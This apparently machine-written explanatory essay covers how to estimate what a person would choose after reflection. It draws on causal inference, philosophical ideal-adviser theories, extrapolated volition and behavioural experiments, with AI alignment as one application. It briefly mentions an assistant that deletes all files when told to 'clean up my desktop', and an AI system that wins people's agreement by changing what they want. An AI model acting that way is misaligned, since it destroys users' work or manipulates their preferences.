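# What a person would choose after reflection: estimating it with causal models, generative networks and language models

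## What is being asked when we ask what someone would choose after reflection?

People make many choices while angry, hurried or badly informed, and afterwards they or others wonder what they would have chosen in a better state. For example, Ana's manager blames her in a meeting for a colleague's mistake, and she resigns by e-mail afterwards, still angry. Would she have resigned if she had been calm?

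A *considered choice* is what a person would choose under stated conditions of reflection, such as being calm, informed and unhurried. The *conditions of reflection* are the list of changes we imagine making to the person or the situation before asking what she would choose. For Ana, the only change is to her mood. If we also imagined that she knew two colleagues were about to take her side, she could well choose differently. Philosophers disagree about which changes should be on the list, but every list raises the same difficulty as Ana's: she was angry, so nobody saw what she would have done if she had been calm.

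### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl puts questions that can sound almost alike on three separate levels of a "ladder of causation". "How often do calm people resign?" is a question about association. "How often would people resign if something made them calm?" is about intervention. "Would Ana, who was angry and did resign, have resigned if she had been calm?" is a counterfactual question.

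Association can be estimated by counting. In symbols, it is P(resign | calm), the probability of resigning given calm. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the ladder, gives the example that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, which sales records alone can show. An employer could similarly compare how often staff resign among those who describe themselves as calm and those who do not. If the calm staff seldom resign, they may also have better managers, who could be the reason they stay.

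An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and leaves its usual causes alone. The probability that someone resigns when an intervention makes them calm is written P(resign | do(calm)). An employer could estimate something close to this by choosing half of the staff by lottery and having the mail system hold any resignation from that half until the next morning. Staff in the two halves should then have a similar mix of good and bad managers, so a difference in resignations would be hard to attribute to their managers.

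A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, given what did happen. For Ana, the probability that she would have resigned if calm is P(resign_calm | angry, resigned), where the subscript is the imagined mood and the facts of the case follow the bar. These facts are evidence about her. She resigned after a meeting that many employees would have shrugged off, and she may have had a half-written resignation letter in her drafts since spring. The average from the mail experiment mixes her with people who would not resign in any mood.

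A teaching example in *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines* (Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) shows how far apart the answers can be. A robot gives half of all patients, chosen at random, a treatment against blindness. For 99 patients in 100, the treatment saves their sight, and they go blind without it. One in 100 has a rare condition that reverses this, so the treatment blinds them and they would see without it. Someone watching the clinic sees half of the patients go blind. If a doctor overrides the robot and treats everybody, one in 100 goes blind; if she treats nobody, 99 do. Suppose a patient received the treatment and went blind. She must have the rare condition, so she would certainly have kept her sight without the treatment. A doctor who relied on the general figures would wrongly tell her that she would almost certainly have gone blind anyway. Similarly, even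 if we found that calm stops most people from resigning, Ana could be an exception.

A model that answers counterfactual questions also answers questions about interventions and associations, as *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* explains, but the reverse does not hold. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for almost all systems of causes, data from one level of the ladder leave questions on the higher levels open. A bigger staff survey therefore cannot replace the mail experiment, and a bigger mail experiment cannot by itself settle Ana's case. Some of the missing information has to come from assumptions. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* when the available data and the stated assumptions together fix its value. When they do not, more data of the same kind will not fix it either, and one can at best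 find a range.

### Why nobody can observe the answer

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this obstacle the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name still in use. Each unit of study (a person, a plot of land, a room) has two potential responses, one under a treatment and one under the alternative, and the treatment's effect on that unit is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both responses for the same unit. Holland's example is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. Her teachers can see her test score at the end of the year, but not the score she would have got from the standard programme that same year.

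Holland described two ways around the problem, both of which depend on assumptions that no test can confirm. One is to assume that the unit stays the same from one trial to the next. Most of us do this when we flick a light switch, see the room light up, and assume it would otherwise have stayed dark. This is valid only if the room behaves today as it did yesterday and the earlier trial had no lasting effect. People seldom meet either condition. If Ana went through the same meeting again after a good night's sleep, she would already have experienced it once and resigned over it.

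The other way, which is statistical, is to estimate an average effect over many units instead of the effect on a single one, as the mail experiment does. That average may be all an employer needs when considering an overnight delay for everyone. But if the delay leads some people to decide against resigning and gives others time to find the courage to resign, the number of resignations may barely change even though many individual choices do.

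Holland also held that a cause has its effect only relative to some alternative, so "Ana resigned because she was angry" is incomplete until we add what she would have been instead, such as calm, mildly annoyed or just tired. He counted something as a cause only if the same unit could have had it or lacked it, which on his account includes schooling but not race. Ana's anger on one afternoon easily qualifies. A lifelong quick temper is a harder case, because without it Ana starts to seem like a different person.

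Some people doubt that the question means anything, because no observation could answer it. Bareinboim and colleagues mention the statistician Philip Dawid as a sceptic about the counterfactual level. They hold that anyone who accepts that a definite set of causal mechanisms produced the events has already accepted the counterfactuals too, whether or not anyone can discover them. It is easy to accept that such mechanisms exist for drugs and billiard balls, but it is a real assumption for a choice like Ana's, and the methods that follow Pearl all make it.

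In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg observed that people go to greater extremes in their claims about what would have happened because they know that no one can prove them wrong. He also said that they reach these judgements by consulting a mental model of how the other person thinks and acts. Ana's friend and her manager each rely on their own model of her. The friend is sure that Ana would never have sent the e-mail if she had been calm, while the manager is sure that she had been on her way out for a year.

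### What she will choose, and what she ought to choose

A forecast of what Ana will choose next week is easier to grade, because we can observe what she does. Her later choice is evidence about her considered choice, but it can be misleading. By next week she will have slept, talked to her family and looked at her savings. If she asks for her job back, it may be because she has calmed down or because she is worried about money. If she stands by her resignation, it may be out of pride, even though she would not have resigned if she had been calm.

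Ana may be the best witness to whether she would have sent the e-mail if she had been calm, but she has now seen what came of it, and that can affect her answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking users to judge what an AI system produces on the spot and again after the consequences have become visible. The later judgement rests on more information, but the user's preferences may also have changed in the meantime.

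What Ana *ought* to choose is a separate question. Even when perfectly calm, she might resign foolishly, or stay in a job that all her friends think she should leave. When we estimate her considered choice, we predict what she would choose with all the values and weaknesses that the conditions of reflection leave in place. To say what she ought to do, we also need a standard, such as her welfare or her duties to her family, and calming her down does not provide one. The main reason for wanting to know someone's considered choice is the common belief that it has more authority than a hasty one, but that belief needs a separate argument.

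### The tools, in plain words

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities given the variables that point to it. For cases like Ana's, arrows might run from "hostile meeting" to "anger", and from "anger" and "other job offer" to "resigns". The table for "resigns" would give the probability of resigning for each combination of anger and job offer. Such a network gives associations efficiently and, if the arrows stand for causes, also gives the effects of interventions. It does not give counterfactuals, because its tables describe people in Ana's position and contain nothing specific to her.

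A *structural causal model* replaces each table with an equation that determines a variable from its direct causes and its *background factors*, which are everything unmeasured that helps determine the variable in a particular case. Bareinboim and colleagues write each equation as v ← f(pa, u), where pa stands for the variable's direct causes inside the model and u for its background factors. The model also includes a probability distribution over the background factors. In many applications, they add, these factors represent individual units, such as patients or customers. Ana's background factors include her savings, her pride and how she slept. Once all her background factors are fixed, the model gives exactly one outcome for each mood, so we can rerun her case with a different mood.

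The hard part is finding out what her background factors were. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with two hidden dice, where a sum of two determines both dice but a sum of seven leaves six possible combinations. The blinded patient's case is like a sum of two, since only the rare condition could explain it. An angry resignation is more like a sum of seven, since several different background factors could explain it.

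A *generative model* learns a probability distribution and can draw new examples from it. For instance, a model trained on photographs of faces can produce faces that belong to no real person. Similarly, a model trained on personnel records could produce a calm employee who resigns or stays, but this would be a new employee. Producing a calm version of Ana requires additional methods.

A *language model* is a generative model for text, trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, explains that a language model can continue any text, and that OpenAI trains its own further on conversations so that they respond as an assistant. This makes a language model the easiest of the tools to use, because one can describe Ana's afternoon and ask what she would choose after reflection.

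Current language models use a neural network design called the *transformer*. A neural network is a very large mathematical function containing numbers that training adjusts gradually. In a transformer, an operation called *attention* computes, for each token, how much information to take from the other tokens in the sequence, so that the processing of "resigned" near the end of a story can use information from "angry" near its beginning. A fluent answer about a calm Ana could come from a computation that in effect reruns her case, or from one that continues a familiar kind of story about people who calm down and reconsider.

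### Who wants to know

Welfare economists usually judge a policy by whether it gives people more of what they choose. That makes sense as long as people's choices are good evidence of what benefits them. When a choice looks like a mistake, some economists instead judge the policy by what the person would have chosen without the mistake.

In medicine, doctors can try to help a patient make a considered choice instead of estimating what it would be. A patient who has just heard a diagnosis may agree to surgery out of fear. Decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or programs that set out the options and their likely results, are meant to help her think the choice through. An unconscious patient can't use them, so relatives and doctors have to estimate what she would have wanted.

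Recommender systems, the programs that pick the next video or product to show someone, mostly learn from clicks and viewing time. These record what people did in whatever state they happened to be in. *Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, says that applications built to maximise engagement can fail the long-term interests of the people who use them.

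The same document applies the idea of considered choice to the design of an AI assistant, treating a person's reliance on Claude as acceptable if she "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may be content never to learn to write it, but the same help may be wrong for someone who has said she wants to improve. Anthropic also separates what a user wants right now from her final goals and her wellbeing. It warns Claude against assuming too much about what she "really" wants, and says Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. OpenAI gives similar advice, with the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files.

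It is easy to ask a person what they want while they are there. If Ana dictates her resignation to an assistant, it could offer to hold the letter until morning, but an assistant handling her mail while she is on a plane has to guess what she would want. Even a clear request may not reveal what an informed user would want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that many people ask for AI that simulates a human, which some researchers class as a "dark pattern", a design that works against its users. Users who knew of this objection would have to weigh it against the appeal of human-like company, and we can't tell from their original request what they would decide.

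Some designers therefore have users reflect first. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a language model lead users through a dialogue about their values before they state how an AI system should act. Its rationale is that people in unfamiliar situations form their preferences as they reflect, rather than starting with finished ones. If so, the calm preference we hope to estimate for Ana may not have existed until she sat down to think, and may depend on how the thinking went. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that an AI system that takes part in this process can win people's agreement by changing what they want. It also describes preferences as layered, from the momentary to the long-term, with no obvious rule for which layer an AI system should obey. Ana, for example, wants never to sit through such a meeting again but also wants the career this job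 would lead to, and she might hold both wishes just as firmly when calm.

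## Which kind of reflection counts?

If Ana would be torn even when calm, being calm may not be enough. Philosophers who want to say what is good for a person have usually imagined her knowing all the relevant facts, picturing each option vividly and making no mistakes in reasoning. These accounts are called *full-information theories*, or *ideal-adviser theories* when the improved person advises the actual one. Philosophers mostly developed them to define a person's good or her reasons for acting, which takes more than predicting her choice. But each theory lists conditions for reflection, and anyone estimating a considered choice has to choose such a list.

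### Facts, logic and an adviser

In 1979, Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and clearly confronts her desires with the relevant information and corrects her errors of logic. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. The professor would prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard did not appal him, and the therapy might well remove that feeling. One colleague might say that the therapy had cured him of snobbery, and another that it had destroyed his loyalty. Brandt's definition does not distinguish between the two, because it considers only whether the feeling survives exposure to the facts.

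Peter Railton (1986) added an adviser. For an actual person, A, the adviser is A+, a version of A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about himself and his circumstances. A+ tells us what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he were in A's actual position, "not what he currently wants" (quoted in the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, 2007). Railton calls what A+ would want A to desire A's "objective interests" (Zhuang, 2025, *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*).

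The adviser is meant to avoid the *conditional fallacy*, which Robert Shope named in 1978. Suppose we define what is good for Ana as whatever she would choose for herself if she were calm and fully informed. Being calm and informed would change her situation as well as her judgement, and some of what is good for her depends on her actual situation. If she were calm, she wouldn't need a walk to cool off, and if she knew employment law, she wouldn't need a lawyer. The definition therefore implies that the actual Ana, who is furious and knows no law, needs neither. Railton's A+ avoids this problem because he advises someone he knows to be angry and ignorant.

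Michael Smith gave a similar account in the 1990s, but of reasons instead of welfare. On his view, a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances. In his example, a squash player has just lost badly and wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands, but the actual player would lash out if he got that close, so his rational self would want him to leave the court. Smith's rational self has the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and she makes her desires coherent by adding some and dropping others. He expected all fully rational people to reach the same desires about the same circumstances, whereas Railton allowed one person's good to differ from another's.

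Some difficulties remain even with the adviser. A+ may want A to want something for reasons that nobody could explain or prove to A, and then it would be unreasonable for A to want it. Railton's phrase "to seek" helps where A only has to act. For Ana, we still have to choose between asking what she would do with her letter if she were calm and asking what a calm Ana would tell the angry Ana to do with it.

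### Extrapolating a whole person

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked for still more. He proposed that a future superintelligent AI should aim to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together.

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Correcting that one belief is enough to show that Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and if he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's *volition*, his word for what a person wants in this extended sense. More information alone might not have ruled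 out the murder, since Fred could know everything about Steve and still hate him.

Three quantities describe how an extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he would not understand a volition at long distance. When spread and muddle are too large, Yudkowsky wants the AI to stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

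The word "coherent" refers to agreement among many people's volitions, where a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent. Ana's case needs only the extrapolation. Yudkowsky sets a strict limit for people who help each other. They should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. By this rule, Ana's friend could hide Ana's phone for an hour, but could not withdraw her resignation on the theory that a wiser Ana would approve.

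### Opinions that survive every counter-argument

In *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, Cailloux and Meinard (2019) ask which of a person's opinions would hold up against all counter-arguments, instead of imagining an ideal person. The person herself judges the arguments. They write for decision analysts, who help clients make up their minds.

They start with a set of propositions, such as "I should resign", and a set of all the arguments that bear on them. An argument *supports* a proposition if the person thinks that, should the argument hold, she ought to accept the proposition. It *trumps* another argument if she thinks that it makes the other ineffective. Since she may think so today and not tomorrow, Cailloux and Meinard tie these verdicts to a *perspective*, which takes in the arguments she has in mind but also such things as her mood. The definitions are then:

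- An argument is *decisive* if no argument trumps it from any perspective she could take.
- A proposition is *justifiable* if at least one decisive argument supports it.
- A proposition is *untenable* if, for each argument in its favour, some decisive argument trumps it from every perspective.
- Her *deliberated judgment* is the set of all justifiable propositions.

For example, someone expects rain because the forecast predicts it. She then thinks of a counterargument that, for her, trumps the first: forecasts are often wrong. But she would also accept that forecasts are right more often than wrong. A longer argument that contains all of these points may be decisive for her. If so, "It will rain" belongs to her deliberated judgment, even if she has never heard the longer argument and currently denies that it will rain.

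Nobody can observe a deliberated judgment directly, because the person would have to take up every possible perspective. The analyst builds a model of which arguments support which propositions and which arguments trump others, then checks it by asking the person about them. Cailloux and Meinard imagine a politician who wonders whether to promise more public money for biodiversity. The analyst's model favours the promise because a survey suggests that voters would like it. For the model to pass the check, the politician must agree that the survey supports the promise. If she thinks an objection trumps this argument, such as that the survey's measure is very rough, the model must contain a reply that she thinks trumps the objection. The model must also contain an answer she accepts to every argument for a proposition it rejects.

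Cailloux and Meinard prove that, under certain conditions, any model that passes this test gives exactly the person's deliberated judgment. One condition is that mood alone never makes her waver about whether a counter-argument works; she wavers only if some further argument trumps it. Other conditions exclude endless or circular chains of arguments. Cailloux and Meinard call these conditions "quite heroic" and prove a second theorem that needs them only for a smaller set of arguments, provided that this set covers the topic. An analyst could also ask the client to promise not to let her mood sway her, though she might later regret the promise. The paper is largely theoretical, and they leave trials with real clients to later work.

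This approach is attractive because it uses the person's own standards. However, it only identifies propositions that she would accept. Ana could accept every argument for staying and still send the letter. To infer a considered choice from a deliberated judgment, we also have to assume that the person would act on her conclusion.

### Can the ideal self speak for the actual one?

Connie Rosati thought that full information would make the adviser a very different person from the one she advises. Norlin (1995) sets out the argument in a review of Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. What is good for a person must connect with what she cares about, but to understand all her options fully, her adviser needs emotional capacities that the person may lack. Suppose she freely tells her friends their faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her adviser must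 feel with them, and may then want her to stop. If she has no such empathy, she may not care what her adviser wants, so it is unclear why the adviser's wishes should determine her good.

Norlin replies that the argument applies only if the adviser must know everything about the options. An adviser who knew only as much as the actual person is capable of knowing would stay closer to that person, and Rosati might accept such a theory. Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Ana would roughly meet these conditions after sleeping and making a few phone calls.

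David Sobel (1994) doubted that any adviser could compare whole lives. Gwern summarises his reasoning in *Against utilitarianism*, on the forum LessWrong. The adviser must know what each possible life is like to live. If she lives through them one after another and remembers them, her memories change how she experiences the later lives, so she no longer experiences them as the actual person would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she judges them from different standpoints, and her verdicts may contradict each other. Either way, she has no single verdict that deserves full trust.

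Gwern replies that Sobel requires an adviser who never errs, a standard that no moral system meets. This reply helps anyone who only wants an estimate, because estimates may be rough. It helps less if Sobel is right that there is no neutral standpoint, because there would then be no correct verdict to estimate. Another reply denies that living a life is the best way to judge it. In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an article on applying extrapolated volition to one person, a commenter who is evidently Yudkowsky points out that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a great idea, but he does not want that craving to count as a reason to give him heroin.

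### Experiences that no one can know in advance

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a related problem for ordinary decisions. A person can't choose an option for what it would be like without knowing what it would be like. Some experiences, such as the taste of durian fruit, are hard to know from description. Others, such as having a first child, can also change what a person wants. If we give a childless woman full knowledge of parenthood, her answer may no longer reflect the preferences of the woman we meant to ask.

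People often make good guesses about new experiences from similar ones. A shopper who likes red, green and purple grapes has good reason to expect to like yellow ones, and someone who enjoys novelty has a reason to try durian whatever it tastes like. This reasoning is much less help when the experience changes the person who has it. Suppose Ana is thinking of leaving her office job to open a restaurant. She can look up how many restaurants fail in their first year, but not whether three years of running one would make her unable to bear an office again, or whether the preferences she would have by then should count now.

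### The order of the arguments

Even if information could be complete, it would have to arrive in some order. In the LessWrong post *Alignment* (2024), Oleg Trott proposed telling a very capable AI to do what a chosen person would have wanted after careful thought. A reply collected objections, including one that a commenter called Marcello had made sixteen years earlier, that people's mood when they hear arguments can influence which ones they come to trust.

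What Ana already believes affects how she weighs what she hears next, so two rounds of reflection on the same facts can end differently. If she first hears that three colleagues left because of her manager, a later offer of promotion may look like a bribe. If she hears of the promotion first, the three departures may look like vacancies. Being calm, informed and unhurried does not determine the order in which she learns the facts, so "what she would choose after reflection" may not refer to any one choice.

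A common response is to run the reflection in many orders and combine the results. Commenters on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* discuss a "parliament" of simulated versions of one person. One, who appears to be Yudkowsky, sees hardware as the only limit on the number of voices. Another asks why voting should settle conflicts within a person when people don't accept it as a final answer to conflicts between them. The question is fair, because the result would depend on the voting rule as well as on Ana.

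Cailloux and Meinard in effect discard whatever depends on the order. An argument is not decisive if some order would lead Ana to a perspective from which an objection trumps it. What remains is robust, but there may be very little of it. The next section covers experiments on how strongly order and mood sway real people.

### One answer or several

Some participants in the *Alignment* exchange think the whole idea fails if reflection can lead the same person to different conclusions. The long list of objections there includes Richard Ngo's point that there is no canonical way to "scale up" a human being, so someone has to choose arbitrarily which abilities to improve. The list's compiler concludes that the notion of an AI with human values is itself confused.

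Another participant agrees that values depend on the path but denies that this matters much. They argue that many possible worlds would delight people compared with the lives they lead now, so picking one of them at random would be a very good outcome. Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2004 that if there are several stable end points, each best by its own standard, any of them will do as long as it is a nice place to live. One participant suggests stopping early, because someone twice as clever who thinks for ten times as long with ten times the information might reach fairly consistent conclusions, even if unlimited reflection would lead to many different ones. They compare this to a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many separate low points up close.

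Picking at random is acceptable only if some standard already shows that all the options are good. Ana doesn't have such a standard. Staying and leaving may both be bearable, but a coin toss would not tell her which she would have chosen after reflection. Still, a set of answers can be useful. One comment on *Against utilitarianism* compares a person's well-being to baldness, which has borderline cases that a good definition should leave open. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, the commenter says, the two lives may be incomparable. The proportions also matter for prediction. If a calm Ana would keep her job in 95 of 100 rounds of reflection, we can predict her choice more confidently than if she would keep it in 50.

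Finding out about Ana's savings or the old letter in her drafts may tell us which way she leans, but it will not remove a split that comes from the order in which she happens to think of things. Yudkowsky's spread covers both our ignorance about her and this effect of order.

Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, is more sceptical. He argues that without strong empirical assumptions, idealised attitudes cannot serve as a "privileged and authoritative" standard of value. People can still make mistakes in pursuing what they already value, and they can decide how much authority to give to various processes and hypothetical selves. But they cannot forever try to approximate the self they would become, and must at some point create themselves. David Enoch (2005), quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, asks why ideal conditions should matter if a person's attitudes make things good for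 her. A watch needs a charged battery because it tracks a time that does not depend on its reading. If the reading determined the time, the watch would be right even with a flat battery.

These objections seem strong against the claim that each person has one true set of values to discover. They are much weaker against an estimate of what Ana would choose under conditions that someone has good reason to care about. The best reason may be that Ana herself asked for those conditions.

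### What a specification must state

Yudkowsky notes that someone could use the word "volition" for a process that replaces a person with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. "Considered choice" is just as easy to misuse, so a researcher has to specify the conditions of reflection before estimating what a person would choose.

A researcher estimating what Ana would choose after reflection has to specify whether reflection changes her mood, her information, her reasoning skill, her wish to be a better person, or some combination of these. A word like "rational" is too vague to show which are included. If her information changes, the researcher should specify whether that includes experiences or only facts. The researcher also has to decide whether the reflective Ana chooses for herself or advises the angry Ana.

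The next choice is how much calmer and better informed Ana should be. She could be as calm as on an ordinary afternoon, or so calm that an insult means nothing to her. She could know what two phone calls would tell her, or she could know everything. The larger the change, the stronger Rosati's worry that the result no longer connects with what Ana cares about.

How long she reflects matters for similar reasons. A night may be enough for anger to pass, but over a year she may gain new friends and ambitions. The order of events can also matter more over a longer period, so the researcher should either fix that order or average over many possible orders.

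Someone must also decide which kind of reflection counts. Yudkowsky wanted people's own wishes to determine which of their desires count, but he conceded that programmers would have to choose the starting procedure. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but worried that this would let people from the past veto the future, since an American of 1800 would have recoiled from much of life in 2000. The problem is more manageable with one person and one letter, because Ana can set the terms herself on a quiet day, much as people give a friend their car keys before a party.

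She might ask us to keep her savings, knowledge and history as they were that afternoon, but lower her anger to its usual workday level. She would have one night to think, with only the arguments that occur to her, and would then decide what to do with the letter. The estimate would be the share of such nights after which she sends it.

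## How do choices change when people calm down, learn more or take more time?

Ana's terms combine less anger with a night to think. If she then kept her job, we could not tell which had changed her decision. Researchers can separate such effects by changing one thing for one group and comparing its choices with those of a similar group, or by asking the same people before and after the change. Angry resignations are hard to study this way, so most of the evidence comes from smaller decisions, such as those about snacks, light bulbs and vaccines.

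### Hunger and other passing states

Hunger is easier to study than anger because it comes and goes on a schedule. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later, either fruit or something less healthy, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. They also knew whether the snack would arrive after lunch or late in the afternoon. The two choice times and two delivery times made four groups of 50.

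Among people choosing a snack to arrive after lunch a week later, 26 per cent of those who had just eaten chose an unhealthy one, compared with 44 per cent of those who were hungry. For snacks due late in the afternoon, the figures were 56 and 78 per cent. Being hungry when choosing therefore added about 20 percentage points in both cases, although that hunger would be gone when the snack came. People did allow for how hungry they would be in a week, but they could not fully set aside how they felt when they chose.

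Psychologists call this a *hot-cold empathy gap*. People in an aroused or "hot" state misjudge what they will want when they are "cold", and vice versa. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had tried it and become curious. Similarly, once Ana is calm, she may underestimate how much the insult mattered to her that afternoon, which is another reason to be careful with what she tells us later.

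A week after the first choice, Read and van Leeuwen let everyone pick any snack, without mentioning their earlier choice. About 70 of the 99 people who had ordered fruit now took something unhealthy, while about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. Changes in hunger cannot explain this, because even among people who had just had lunch on both occasions, 62 per cent of those who had ordered fruit switched.

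Read and van Leeuwen's explanation is that people give extra weight to whatever they will enjoy immediately. They use a formula from economics for the present value of a series of benefits:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

Here u₀ is the benefit now and u₁, u₂ and so on are the benefits in later periods. The number δ reduces a benefit a little for each period of delay, while β, which is below 1 for an impatient person, reduces every later benefit. In their numerical example, a healthy option gives 25 units of benefit in the first period and 200 in the second, and an unhealthy one gives 100 in each. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, a person who will eat at once values the healthy option at 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the unhealthy one at 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, so she chooses the unhealthy one. If she orders one period ahead, with the same tastes and mood, none of the benefits is immediate. She values the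 healthy option at 0.5 × 225 = 112.5 and the unhealthy one at 0.5 × 200 = 100, so she orders the healthy one.

Calm and distance are therefore separate conditions of reflection. For Ana, we need to say whether she is calmly deciding about a letter that will go out next month or about one she is about to send. The choice made in advance may not be the more considered one, though many people would call it that, because it is easy to be strict about what we will do later. Read and van Leeuwen compare their participants to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette.

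A shortage of money can also be temporary. Kansikas, Mani and Niehaus (2026) studied low-income households in rural Kenya that were due to receive a cash transfer. Households that received the money later in the year had higher incomes a year and a half afterwards, but households' willingness to wait was sensitive to small changes in cash flow around the time they decided. A household might turn down the later payment because money was short that week, even if it would have been better off waiting. For Ana, a large bill arriving on the morning of the meeting could affect her choice as much as her temper.

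### New information

Compact fluorescent light bulbs cost more to buy than incandescent ones but use less electricity. Shoppers who choose incandescent bulbs may dislike fluorescent ones, or they may not know or think about the running costs. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, tried to distinguish these explanations with two randomized experiments. In one, the same people chose between bulbs before and after receiving information about energy costs. *The Lightbulb Paradox*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized trials, gives a sample of 2,620 survey participants.

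Allcott and Taubinsky treat the change in a person's choices as a measure of how much ignorance and inattention had distorted them. The information made efficient bulbs more attractive on average, but informed buyers still differed in which bulbs they chose. The researchers conclude that moderate subsidies for efficient bulbs may make buyers better off, but that ignorance and inattention alone do not justify banning incandescent bulbs. These problems would justify a ban only if few informed buyers still wanted incandescent bulbs.

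The researchers could predict the direction because they knew what information buyers would get. A leaflet about bulbs that fail early would presumably have pushed buyers the other way. We can't say whether being better informed would make Ana more likely to resign without knowing what she would learn from her phone calls.

Telling people about energy costs just before they choose also draws their attention to those costs, which some of them may have known already. To estimate an informed choice, we have to decide whether being informed means knowing the relevant facts or also having them in mind when choosing. Ana may know what her rent is and still not think of it while she types her letter.

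### A night to think

People who have a night to think about a purchase usually offer less for it. *Giving stated preference respondents “time to think”* (Cook, Jeuland and colleagues, 2011) compared surveys of about 2,500 people in India, Bangladesh, Mozambique and Vietnam. Interviewers described a new vaccine against cholera or typhoid and asked people whether they would buy it at various prices. Some respondents answered during the first visit, while others kept the information overnight and answered when the interviewer returned the next day.

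Having a night to think reduced what people said they would pay by about 40 per cent on average, or 36 per cent without one extreme estimate from Vietnam. Many of the comparisons were too uncertain to rule out chance, and the reduction for cholera vaccine in Kolkata was as small as 12 per cent by one method. But the direction of the effect was quite consistent. Vietnamese respondents chose between a cholera vaccine, a typhoid vaccine and neither, and in 16 of 18 tasks "neither" was more popular among those who had the night to think. People with extra time were also more certain of their answers.

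Cook and colleagues suggest several reasons. A respondent may say yes to please the interviewer or, after half an hour of talking about vaccines, forget what else the household needs. Overnight, people can look up more information or work out what they want. Most respondents also talked to their spouse or family, so they had other people's views as well as more time. This may be realistic for vaccines, which a family often buys together. For Ana, however, thinking about the letter alone overnight and discussing it with her husband are different conditions, because he may have strong views about her salary.

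In a Swedish experiment reported in *Mimicking Real-Life Decision Making in Health* (2020), 613 people chose which unexpected findings from a genetic test they would want to hear about. Those who had time to think chose more consistently, and 92 per cent of that group said they had used the time. Most of them had read the information, and 24 per cent had discussed it with their family.

Lower offers and more consistent answers are not necessarily closer to what people would really do. Economists welcomed the lower offers because people often say they would pay more than they do. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods for making survey answers more realistic. It distinguishes studies that compare the answers with real or realistic choices from studies that only compare two sets of hypothetical answers. The vaccine surveys are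 of the second kind, because the improved vaccines were not yet on sale.

Researchers in rural South Africa could compare people's answers with their behaviour, and Haghani and colleagues describe the study as an apparent exception to the usual pattern. The municipality around Durban had installed urine-separating toilets, but many households disliked them. The researchers asked 803 households what payment they would accept for bringing a 20-litre container of urine to a collection point. The payment was meant to encourage people to use the toilets. About a fifth of the households had 24 hours to consider their answers.

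For a weekly delivery with a half-hour walk, households that answered at once asked for 1.71 rand in cash on average, and those given an extra day asked for 0.24 rand. This difference could be due to chance, but for a five-minute walk the households with extra time clearly asked for less. The researchers then ran the programme in one of the communities, with walks of less than half an hour. Nobody took part for 5 rand, but 48 per cent of households made at least one delivery for 10 rand, and 74 per cent did for 20 rand. Both groups had greatly underestimated the payment they would need, and the group with the extra day had underestimated it by more.

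A night at home may remind people how much they need money. That would explain both the vaccine and the container results, because people would offer less for a vaccine and find a small payment more tempting. In South Africa, the households with extra time clearly preferred cash to goods of the same value, while the others did not. But a night at home does not show anyone what it is like to carry 20 kilograms over rough ground in the heat. Paul pointed out this difference between facts and experience for larger decisions. Ana can spend a night thinking about unemployment and still not know how she would feel after two months of it.

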